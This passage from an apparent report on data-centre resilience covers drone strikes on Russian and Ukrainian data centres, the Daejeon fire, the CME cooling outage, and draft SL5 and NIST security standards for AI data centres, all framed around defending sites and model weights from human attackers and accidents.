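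Like Amazon in the Gulf, Yandex had planned for customers to switch between its own sites, but it now advised them not to rely on that alone. It arranged for three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help customers move quickly. Cole reports that drones also targeted VK's data centres that month, so customers who moved to a competitor were still at risk. On 10 October, between the second and third strikes, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes, so a business that lost sales because its website went down may have to bear the loss itself.

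Restoring the damaged sites takes longer than rerouting work. Yandex gave no date for it, saying a timeline was "very difficult" to give, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). The following week, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The strike could not interrupt services because the site had not opened, but it may delay capacity that Sberbank was counting on.

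Any chips lost at Sasovo and Vladimir would be hard to replace. Connor Martin notes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that Yandex's three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia cannot easily obtain. Sanctions had already slowed Yandex's upgrades, and its supercomputer Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021, later fell to between 101st and 200th. A Western operator would need money and time to replace burned chips, while Yandex would also need to find someone willing to break or evade export controls. By 12 October, Yandex had not disclosed whether the strikes damaged any of the three supercomputers.

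### What the strikes say about the decree

The first strike on Yandex came about six weeks after Putin signed the decree, too soon for the damage to show that compulsion had failed. In six weeks a company can put up some nets and perhaps move a generator, but it cannot design, buy and build serious protection for a large site. Yandex has not said publicly what it had installed by then, and without the decree the damage might have been the same or worse.

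The strikes do not show that Yandex neglected its defences, because Ukraine had its own reasons for choosing these targets. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes a campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, which had not previously included their data centres. A change in Ukrainian targeting can make a well-defended operator look careless, and a pause in the strikes could make the decree look effective. A fair test would compare hardened and unhardened sites after attacks with similar weapons.

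In Russia, owners had been liable for inadequate drone defence since August, but the state was still working out its own part in October. After the strikes, Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said that his ministry was working with the Defence Ministry on security at Yandex sites. "We are discussing how to protect these facilities," he added.

On 2 November Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state, as Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reported. On 7 December he extended the August decree so that the government can take over data centres that do not comply. Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026) says the government plans to use the reserved capacity to support its "whitelists" of approved online services.

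According to Cole, the plan would cover commercial data centres that lease out capacity and exempt corporate ones, such as those of banks. Operators may lease the reserve to other customers if they can clear it within 24 hours, and those without enough free space would have to disconnect lower-priority customers. The government does not intend to pay for any of this, although the reserved capacity is worth up to 20 billion roubles (roughly $240 million) a year. Operators are likely to raise prices and offer discounts to customers who accept that they may lose their servers at short notice.

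A reserve of one-tenth is enough for a small attack. If ten equal sites are each 90% full and one shuts down, the spare space in the other nine is exactly enough to carry its work. If two shut down, the remaining eight can take only 44% of the displaced work. Yandex lost two whole sites and part of a third in four days. The government would need less space if it rescued only the services on its own lists, but all other displaced services would stay offline. The reserve is ordinary server space, mostly near the same two cities, so it could not replace a supercomputer.

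### Ukraine sends its records abroad

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law barred state bodies from keeping their data in commercial clouds, and the government ran on servers in its own buildings. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, according to an account Microsoft published that June. The change let ministries store data with foreign companies, including in other countries. Microsoft wrote that an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data centre, and that within ten weeks officials had moved many of the central government's most important systems to the cloud. The company valued the free technology services it provided for the effort at $107 million.

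Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices that carried copies of Ukrainian data out of the country. The company reported helping to move more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) by the end of 2022, including population, property and tax records. Ten petabytes would fill about 125 such devices, at about 80 terabytes each.

Ukraine's government decided what to save and changed the law that prevented its transfer abroad, while companies supplied equipment, engineers and space in countries that Russia was not bombing. Much of this help was free, and it depended on goodwill that a less sympathetic government might not receive. Russia, for example, was under Western sanctions and could hardly have asked the same companies for help.

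Data centres in Ukraine remained vulnerable despite the copies abroad. In July 2026, a Russian strike damaged a major one in Kyiv, forcing several local internet providers to suspend some or all of their service. Heavier attacks began on 23 September, when a strike disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Antoniuk's article on the third Yandex strike refers to at least six damaged data centres, while Meduza's report of 8 October counts the data centres of at least eight companies, some of which Russia hit more than once. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Zelensky cited these attacks when he acknowledged the strikes on Russia two weeks later.

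A property register stored abroad survives such a strike, but a family in Kyiv without an internet connection still cannot consult it. Local networks have to be near their users, so Ukraine must defend and repair them in place. Dispersal abroad works best for data and services that can be used remotely.

### Why records travel more easily than training clusters

A ministry can keep working while its files are copied to another site, and if the copy is lost, it can make another. But operators have to shut down a training cluster before moving it, and it earns nothing until technicians have reassembled and tested it elsewhere.

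Moving an AI cluster is also a much larger physical task than moving data. Over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second link, Ukraine's 10 petabytes would take about three months to send, and a one-terabyte AI model would take less than 15 minutes. A 100-megawatt cluster would have to be moved by lorry. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster has about 67,000 chips in more than 8,000 eight-chip servers. The new site must already have 100 megawatts of unused power and matching cooling, because a host country can't supply those in a week.

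Officials can also move the most important records first. The population register is useful once it is safe, even if the archives are still in Kyiv. A developer that rescues a tenth of its chips can do much less with them, because a three-month training run would then take about two and a half years.

Using a model abroad also requires more trust than storing a backup there. A government can encrypt a backup and keep the key, so that the foreign company storing it cannot read it. But chips generally need the weights unencrypted to run or train a model, so whoever controls the machines has a better chance of copying the weights. A developer that wants a working reserve abroad therefore has to choose the host country and the security arrangements there before a war starts, and pay for chips that it may never need.

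## Combined cyber and physical attack: a Ukrainian substation and two data centre failures

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power supply both through computer networks and from the air, and in October 2022 it did both on the same day. This comes close to a combined attack, in which the cyber and physical attacks help each other. But the target was a power network, so it is a poor guide to what a data centre would suffer. Two data centre accidents in the autumn of 2025, a battery fire in South Korea and a cooling failure near Chicago, show some of the possible effects.

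### A blackout on the day of the missiles

Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) investigated the attack for the security company Mandiant. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, they attributed it to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Sandworm was inside the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to the system controlling its substations for up to three months. On 10 October the group used that system to send commands that probably opened circuit breakers, and the power went out. Two days later the group erased data on the victim's office computers.

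The blackout coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's own city. Proska and colleagues wrote that they lacked the evidence to assess whether the two were linked. A date on one of the attackers' files suggests that their tool could have been ready by 23 September, so Sandworm may have been waiting for a particular moment. If it had picked a day at random from then until 10 October, the chance of picking the first day of the strikes would have been one in eighteen. Pure chance is therefore unlikely, but the hackers may have known that missiles were coming without any joint plan. Their data-erasing program never reached the control system, where it would have helped to hide their tracks, so the hackers may not have coordinated well among themselves either.

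It is also unclear whether either attack helped the other. The power was out for less than a day, according to SC Magazine, and Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, suggested that the aim was psychological. Engineers can close an open breaker quickly once they know it is safe, whereas a transformer hit by a missile may need replacing. The greater danger of such timing may be confusion, because people in a city under bombardment will tend to blame a missile for any blackout, and the hackers can stay in the network while repair crews look for missile damage.

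The victim was running a version of its control software that the manufacturer no longer supported. In versions released since 2014, the feature that Sandworm exploited was switched off by default, so an update might have blocked this route. Mandiant investigated the attack with Ukraine's security service, and the British government paid for the work.

### The battery fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at a data centre in Daejeon run by the National Information Resources Service, which hosts computer systems for the South Korean government. The fire burned out one server room, but all 709 systems on the site stopped. Workers had been moving lithium-ion backup batteries from that room to the basement to reduce the fire risk. The batteries stood 60 centimetres from the servers, according to Bizhankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*, while American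 safety standards call for at least 90 centimetres and a fireproof barrier.

The times below come from the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a South Korean government plan for rebuilding public computing.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September, about 20:15 | Fire starts on the fifth floor |
| 26 September, 23:02 | Staff cut power to the burning server room |
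| 27 September, 02:50 to 06:20 | All systems on the site shut down |
| 27 September, 18:00 | Firefighters put the fire out completely |
| 28 September, 05:30 | Cooling works again on the three floors below |
| 28 September, 20:00 | Engineers start restoring systems |
| 14 November | 693 systems are running again in Daejeon |
| 30 December | The last 16 are running, after a move to Daegu |

The shutdown spread far beyond the burned room because the rooms shared a building and its services. Engineers had to restore cooling on the lower floors before they could restart the servers there, and cleaning dust from equipment on the fifth floor took until mid-October.

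South Korea's state auditors published their findings in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reported that contractors had illegally subcontracted the work to two firms not registered to do electrical work. Those firms did not fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulate the cable ends, and the auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. Nobody at the centre checked who the workers were, even though one of the two main contractors had missed all ten progress meetings and a site manager had reported that outside workers were coming.

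Five months earlier, the centre had turned away fire safety inspectors because its server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Yet unregistered contractors could work on live batteries.

The centre's staff also failed to follow their own fire manual, which required them to cut power to the room and bring waterproof sheets before the firefighters arrived. They did neither, and then asked the firefighters to avoid using water. The manual set no target times for recovery, so engineers began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

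The service kept copies of data at centres in other cities, but it had no live duplicate systems that could take over at once. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that only 4.3% of servers had disaster recovery. The government had finished building a backup centre in Gongju in 2023, but budget shortages had delayed its opening.

The worst loss was G-Drive, a store for civil servants' working files, which had no outside backup. It held about 858 terabytes from 125,000 users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, although documents that officials had submitted for approval were also kept in another system. All 858 terabytes would have fit on eleven of the storage devices that Amazon sent to Ukraine.

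The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including the cost to society. The government had also held private data centres to a higher standard than its own. It tightened the law on battery safety for private centres after a 2022 fire at a site belonging to the company SK C&C, but in June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities running the most important public systems still had no separate battery room.

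### The cooling failure near Chicago

CME Group runs one of the world's largest exchanges for derivatives, contracts such as futures whose value depends on the price of something else. Its main computers are in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. CME sold the data centre to the operator CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents space there. CyrusOne had outsourced the daily running of about 50 North American sites to Jones Lang LaSalle, a property services company.

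On 26 November 2025 staff and contractors at Aurora prepared the cooling towers for freezing weather without following the proper procedure, and the cooling system became overloaded. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. The temperature inside passed 38°C on a cold night, although the building never lost power. CME halted trading on the evening of 27 November, and traders from Tokyo to London could not use its oil, gold and interest-rate markets for about ten hours.

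CME had time to prepare, because CyrusOne first told clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m., more than sixteen hours before CME announced the halt, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME also had a backup site near New York. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that CME chose not to switch because its information pointed to a short outage. CME had the off-site capacity that Daejeon lacked, but no arrangement that made switching to it simple.

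The cause is known from company statements and a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed. Other operators can learn less from these sources than from a published audit such as South Korea's. CyrusOne said it had revised its cold-weather procedures and would put more engineers on site. Industry executives quoted by Carrier Management (2025) blamed old cooling technology and a lack of automatic controls that could override human mistakes.

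### How far an accident resembles an attack

Servers overheat whether a contractor or a hacker has stopped the chillers, so these accidents are good evidence of how much can stop working when a support system fails. They are little help in judging how likely an attack is or how hard it would be to carry out. Neither site was a large AI cluster, where the chips produce more heat per rack and leave operators less time to react when cooling fails.

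An attack could be worse than an accident that starts the same way. The engineers at Aurora had no reason to think that someone was falsifying their temperature readings or planned to hit the New York site next. Daejeon's firefighters did not have to fight other fires across the city at the same time. An attacker can also choose when to strike, such as on a public holiday when few staff are on site.

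But a deliberate fire elsewhere may cause less disruption than the Daejeon fire did. Much of the 95-day recovery was due to an ageing building, missing duplicates and the lack of a recovery plan. A well-prepared site could recover much sooner from a fire of the same size, even a deliberate one.

### Removing the shared failures

The most direct lesson from Ukraine is to separate operational technology from office networks, as Proska and colleagues advise. Without that separation, an intruder can reach the power and cooling controls through one infected office computer. An operator can also give cooling, power and door locks each a network of its own. Contractors' remote connections need to be separated too, because they can bypass these divisions. None of this would have prevented the failures in Daejeon or Aurora, where people working on the equipment caused the damage.

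**Manual control** lets staff open valves and start pumps by hand, so a hacker who takes over the cooling controls cannot keep the cooling off. This only works if staff can reach the equipment before the servers overheat, which is a version of the timing rule for guards and intruders. A tank of cold water can give them more time. A hall that produces 10 megawatts of heat releases 18,000 megajoules in 30 minutes. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 megajoules as it warms by 10°C, so the operator needs roughly 430 cubic metres to cool the hall for that long. A 100-megawatt site would need ten times as much.

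Manual control also gives staff more chances to make mistakes like those at Aurora. Automatic limits guard against such mistakes, but a hacker may be able to change them. One compromise is a simple device, such as a thermostat wired directly to a backup pump, that neither a hacker on the network nor a hurried technician can easily override.

**Independent sensors** are also useful because operators often rely on equipment to report its own faults. In the SK C&C fire of 2022, the battery monitoring system showed nothing abnormal until just before the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily. A separate heat or smoke detector, with its own power and network, might have given an earlier warning. It would also make an attack harder, because falsifying one set of readings would no longer be enough. Sensors only help if staff look at the alarms. Before a South Korean government network failed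 in November 2023, the monitoring system had flagged a faulty router at 1:42 a.m., but control room staff routinely kept the notification window closed, the same newspaper reported.

Spare transformers and chillers shorten the wait for a replacement. Large transformers are built to order, which can take a year or more. The 2013 gun attack on California's Metcalf substation showed how exposed they are. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* points out that spare chillers offer limited protection if the fault is in shared controls, pipes, power feeds or procedures. A spare is most useful if it has its own connections and is far enough away to escape the same fire. CyrusOne brought in temporary cooling equipment, which is easier if the site already has somewhere to connect it.

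**Off-site backups** remove the dependence on a single building, but somebody has to decide when to use them. At CME, each hour of waiting seemed reasonable if the repair was about to succeed. A simple rule is to start the switch once the outage has lasted as long as the switch would take. If switching takes three hours, the exchange waits three hours and then switches, so it is offline for at most six hours, twice as long as if it had switched immediately. The rule doesn't account for the risk that the switch goes wrong, which is a good reason to practise switching.

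Live duplicates are expensive. South Korea's plan for 2026 allots 212 billion won to live duplicates of 13 systems, or about 16 billion won each. It allots 94 billion won, or about 0.8 billion each, to 121 other systems, whose data will be copied so that they can be rebuilt on other servers after a failure. The government therefore proposes to reserve live duplicates for services such as the resident register, which should return within an hour, and to allow document and budget systems one to five days. An AI developer could similarly keep a live duplicate of a model that hospitals use, but not of a training run that can resume from a checkpoint.

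**Joint rehearsals** expose gaps between organisations' plans, even when each plan is sensible on its own. At Daejeon, data centre staff wanted to keep the servers dry, while firefighters wanted to put out the fire. A rehearsal could have settled beforehand who would cut the power and when to use water. It might also have shown the fire service where the batteries were. According to The Asia Business Daily, a member of South Korea's parliament pointed out after the fire that firefighters' reports on hazardous materials in buildings leave out lithium batteries.

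Cyber staff, guards, the electricity company and the police all need to take part in exercises for a combined attack. If a fire alarm unlocks the doors, the guards have to consider whether an intruder set it off. The cyber team may want to disconnect the building controls just when engineers need them to restart the cooling. The electricity company has to know whether the site can safely take power again, and the police may want to keep people out of a plant room that engineers need to enter. American utilities already hold such exercises for the grid.

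A realistic drill interrupts service, so managers are tempted to avoid it. South Korea's nuclear power company cuts electricity to its headquarters without warning to test its backup centre, according to the National AI Strategy Committee. The government now requires public bodies with disaster-recovery systems to hold at least one live drill a year.

### Telling a fault from an attack

People responding to a failure may not know for hours or days whether someone caused it deliberately. When CME's markets froze, one trader in Singapore thought the first alert was a hoax, and one in London thought his Wi-Fi had failed.

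A week of American outages in November 2026 raised the same question on a national scale. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), listed the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) did the next day.

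The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them, and the companies also reported no evidence of an attack. The public, however, went on a spree of panic buying, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026).

The explanations show why a quick diagnosis is difficult. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Sandworm had also been in the Ukrainian network for months before the blackout, so a long delay between cause and effect does not distinguish a fault from an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to some systems not restarting properly after staff patched security flaws. An attack also came to light that month, when a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that hackers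 had breached an unclassified CIA system.

A hypothetical example shows what companies and agencies gain by pooling what they know. Suppose a data centre has a cooling fault on 5 days a year and a serious network alarm on 20, and the two are unrelated. They will fall on the same day by chance about 0.27 times a year (5 × 20 ÷ 365). If a combined attack happens once in fifty years, or 0.02 times a year, only about one in fifteen double alarms is an attack.

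Now add a third sign, an unexplained login to the cooling controls, which happens innocently on 10 days a year. All three coincide by chance only 0.0075 times a year. If an attack always produces all three, the probability that such a day is an attack is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.0075) ≈ 73%.

The engineers know about the chiller, the security team knows about the alarm, and a contractor may hold the login records, so each sees only an ordinary fault. For this reason, *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by the consulting firm BRG, urges operators to compare physical, environmental and computer records. A government agency can add information that no single operator has, such as intelligence about a hacking group or a report of the same login at another company's site. The agency needs the operator's engineers to tell it whether it is unusual for a chiller to stop in cold weather.

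Companies and agencies would have to agree before an incident on whom to call at any hour, which records to share, and who decides when to treat a fault as a suspected attack. They also need a safe way to respond before they know the cause. Staff can run the cooling by hand and cut off remote access, which protects the servers whether the cause is a fault or an attack. They should also copy the control system's records before restarting it, because a restart can destroy evidence that investigators need.

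## Draft security standards for AI data centres: SL5 and NIST

No security standard for AI data centres had been finished by the summer of 2026, but two American groups had published drafts. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, released its first version in March. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines, released a narrower draft in July. Both deal mainly with spies and hackers, and neither includes guidance on protecting a site from drones.

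### Why general standards do not fit

Many companies already follow general security standards, such as the international ISO 27001 or NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of protective measures for computer systems. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre where a single company trains its own models. It found that they work well in ordinary offices and data centres but were not designed for AI training.

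General standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a site. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, so monitoring at the site boundary covers little of it. The standards also lack shared terms for events such as the sabotage of a training run, which makes it harder for companies to compare incidents or agree on which ones to report.

A team that detects an intruder may also hesitate to act, because stopping a cluster is expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a one-day shutdown wastes $4.8 million. The Foundation advises companies to write response plans for AI incidents in advance. In the meantime, it recommends starting from NIST's strictest general controls and recording where AI equipment needs something different, in a set of changes called an overlay. A company that already follows the underlying standard only has to learn those changes.

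IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the data centres then being built were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It singled out three neglected dangers: signals that leak from hardware, tampering with parts before delivery, and the covert removal of model weights. Its four recommendations to Western governments were to:

- develop a standard in phases, starting with today's best practice and working up to defence against states
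- pay for research that companies neglect, for example through two new programme managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency
- exchange reports of incidents and near misses with AI companies
- find out which key parts come from China and move their production to more trusted countries

IAPS expects even a voluntary standard to be useful, because a company could use it to prove its security to insurers, investors and customers. Governments could also require it for public contracts or for permission to export chips. In the United States, IAPS wanted NIST's Computer Security Division to write the standard with the agency's AI centre, and NIST's July draft has one author from each.

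### The SL5 draft and its assumed attacker

The Task Force started work in March 2025. A small core team led about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government security experts and staff from firms that rent out data centre space. A separate group of executives gave advice. The people thanked in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The Task Force notes that these people do not necessarily endorse all of the standard.

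The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It also assumes that the attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. A billion dollars is about a thirtieth of the cost of the first phase of Stargate UAE, so a government might think it a reasonable price for a leading model.

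This is the closest thing AI data centres have to a public design basis threat. Unlike the nuclear kind, it describes the attacker's skill, time and money but doesn't list weapons, vehicles or aircraft. It also comes from a private group, so no government has agreed to deal with threats beyond it.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, by 2028 or 2029. Some protections are hard to add later, such as shielding in the walls of a hall already full of servers.

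### Rooms, doors and people

The draft borrows its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in such a room, known as a Red Zone. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure that muffles speech. The draft forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and pipes and cables must pass through the walls without leaving gaps.

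The enclosure also has to contain stray signals. Working computers give off faint radio waves, and their power use varies with the task, so a spy with sensitive equipment can sometimes infer what they are processing. The draft requires radio shielding and filtered power, and bans wireless devices. Racks that process the most valuable models need a second shield rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of a signal to one ten-billionth. The Task Force has not settled whether the racks need that much shielding.

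People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The draft sorts staff into five levels of trust. Only those at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present. Keeping two people in one zone around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. Sensitive operations on the models also need approval from two people.

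Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall of running servers is closer to the first case. Even if guards meet the five-minute limit, the timing rule for guards and intruders means the operator must check that its walls and doors hold for more than five minutes after the first alarm. If the nearest police station is ten minutes away, the operator will need its own guards.

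### An isolated network with a narrow exit

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the protected computers to be isolated from every outside network. The isolated network contains stricter areas, called Weight Enclaves, for machines that work directly with the weights. Only code that staff have tested and digitally signed can run there, and researchers cannot write or change programs as they go. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

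A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit protects the weights even if nobody notices the theft, provided that the model is much larger than the output researchers need. The Task Force has not chosen a figure for the limit. At 32 kilobytes a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a year, or three months if the thief could compress it to a quarter of its size.

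That limit is tight for a company whose models do much of its research. It allows about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for 80 AI agents writing 100 tokens a second each. If the company ran 10,000 such agents and let all their output through, it would need a limit so high that an attacker could copy out the whole model in under three days.

The Task Force suggests discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or combining many results into one. A powerful model could also send out only its plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would then run.

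The wider isolated network can include other buildings, such as an office in San Francisco, if they meet the same rules. Traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Cables carrying an enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas the rules for secret intelligence require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

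### Chips and suppliers

Chips usually need the weights unencrypted, so the Task Force wants chips that keep the weights secret even from the server they run in. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it only internally and re-encrypt it before sending it out. The chip would also reject unsigned code and prove to a remote user which firmware it was running. This approach is called confidential computing. Irregular, an AI security company, notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5 when it is available.

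Current chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and Nvidia does not promise that the protection will withstand physical attacks. A hacker might also leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. Designers have to build these features in before production, years before delivery, and few companies make such chips. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this gives buyers little leverage, so a single operator may struggle to get a feature that a group of operators or a government could obtain.

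The draft also requires companies to keep a list of their suppliers and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Companies should inspect critical parts, for instance with X-rays, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Testing a sample can reveal a design flaw that every chip shares, but it could easily miss tampering with a few chips in a large order.

Training data from outside gets similar treatment, because someone may have planted harmful material in it. Staff hold it in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and people review some or all of what the screening flags. The Task Force acknowledges that no existing method reliably detects material planted by a skilled attacker.

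### RAND's design for running finished models

In August 2026 RAND published a design for secure inference data centres, which would run trained models but not train new ones. Such a site is easier to defend because its software can stay fixed and fewer people need access.

The design divides the system into partitions, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the rest. It also uses data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in one direction only, typically with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. A diode that brings questions in cannot carry the model weights out, but the answers still have to leave through another link, which needs its own controls.

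RAND also calls for formal verification of the rules by which partitions communicate, which means proving mathematically that the design obeys its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that engineers try, a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, though a bribed technician or a tampered chip may not fit them. Proofs are much easier for small systems, which is one reason to leave out every feature that the site can do without.

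These restrictions rule out many ordinary uses. A model with so few connections could not search the web or work in a customer's live database, and its owner could not update it every week. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Earlier that year, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) described a similar approach. Comer and Young started with the losses the owner most wanted to avoid, then removed every step and feature the site did not need. The resulting design had fixed software, no networking and few people on site. They considered this more promising than adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

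Their site would be available only intermittently, for work that can wait. That may suit an analyst studying last month's satellite images, but not an ambulance dispatcher during a flood. If RAND's sites turned out to be similar, an emergency service would need a second site or a simpler model to fall back on.

### What NIST's draft covers

NIST's draft, numbered SP 800-239, deals with commercial sites that have many users and connections to the outside world. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, adapt the agency's earlier work on supercomputers. They divide the computing environment into four zones:

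- **The access zone** is where users, administrators and outside data come in. It includes a gateway that checks requests to the models and passes them on.
- **The computing zone** contains the chips that train and run models, and the fast networks between them.
- **The data storage zone** holds training data and models, and may exchange data with outside systems.
- **The management zone** is where administrators configure the machines, watch for intruders and keep records.

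The zones help show how an intruder might move between them. Each server has a management controller that lets staff operate the server remotely. The controller connects to the management zone and works independently of the server's operating system. An intruder who takes over the controller can change how the server starts and install altered firmware.

Guo and Tomlinson count threats to firmware among the most serious that AI data centres face. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where many security tools cannot inspect it, and harmful code there can survive even if staff replace the disk and reinstall everything on it. The danger is greater where customers rent whole machines, because one customer might leave harmful code behind for the next.

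The controllers also measure temperature, power use and fan speed. If the cooling engineers rely on those readings, a hacker who controls the computers may be able to mislead them, which is another reason to fit independent sensors.

Sharing a site also creates a problem of trust. Customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the building's computers from both. Confidential computing can help because it hides data from the operator too, but this makes it harder for the operator to see whether a customer is running something harmful.

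Guo and Tomlinson propose mostly general remedies. They recommend "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They also recommend that tamper-resistant components check firmware before a server starts, that operators log requests and responses at the gateway, and that a person approve critical actions, such as releasing a new model to customers. Frequent checkpoints, spare hardware, and software that repeats only the lost part of a calculation would keep one failed machine from halting a long training run.

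The SL5 draft specifies an alarm time and a shielding level. SP 800-239 has no comparable figures, so an inspector could not use it to pass or fail a site. The document's stated purpose is to lay the groundwork for later guidelines, which would be voluntary for companies.

### The parts left to a companion effort

NIST's draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology that runs power and cooling, the supply chain and staff. Guo and Tomlinson discuss insiders and tampered parts as threats, but leave full treatment of both to a companion effort. The two drafts therefore cover different layers:

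| Layer | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Fences as one possible extra layer | Left to the companion effort |
| Building | Detailed rules against spying and intrusion | Left to the companion effort |
| Power and cooling | Filtered power; sharing between Red Zones unresolved | Left to the companion effort |
| Computing equipment | Detailed rules for networks and chips | Main subject |
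| Staff | Five levels of trust | Named as a threat; left to the companion effort |
| Suppliers | Inspections and contract terms | Named as a threat; left to the companion effort |

Dividing the work makes sense, since people who understand firmware may know little about chillers. But the July draft leaves out the parts where the fires in the Gulf and Daejeon and the cooling failure near Chicago began, so an operator could follow all of its advice and still be exposed to the same failures.

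The companion effort was at an early stage in July. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a public workshop on 22 and 23 July, organised with the US military's supercomputing programme, to gather views on the standards. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included sessions on operational technology, construction and physical security. Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's AI centre was to present a framework for an AI data centre security standard. By October, an announcement from NSA (2026) referred to NIST's "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the same centre under a new name.

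RAND was also working on a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The July agenda lists a talk by Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard" but gives no details of the standard's requirements. An SL3 standard might matter to more companies than SL5, because many data centres will never hold a model worth spending a billion dollars to steal. It would also fit the phased approach that IAPS recommends.

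NIST took comments on SP 800-239 until 25 September. Operators who wanted the missing parts included had reason to comment, as did fire services and electricity companies, which would have to work with any resulting rules.

### Secrecy and availability in the same building

Designing a data centre to keep secrets can make it harder to keep running. The Task Force lists secrecy, protection from tampering and availability among its aims, but most of the requirements in version 0.1 serve the first two.

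Encryption devices show the conflict on a small scale. A secure device stops all traffic when it fails, because letting data through unencrypted would be worse. Suppose each device is out of service 0.1% of the time, or nearly 9 hours a year. With two in a row, the link fails whenever either one does:

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2%, or about 17.5 hours a year.

A second pair on a separate path would cut this to about two minutes a year if the failures were independent. It would also double the number of devices that staff have to inspect and guard. The Task Force lists backup arrangements for these devices among its open questions.

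Keeping a spare copy of a model raises a similar difficulty. The Gulf strikes showed the value of a copy on another continent, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows a company to keep enclaves at several sites and carry encrypted drives between them. Copying the model costs little, but a second shielded building with vetted staff is expensive. A company that can afford only one such building would have excellent protection against spies, but a fire there would leave it with nowhere to run the model.

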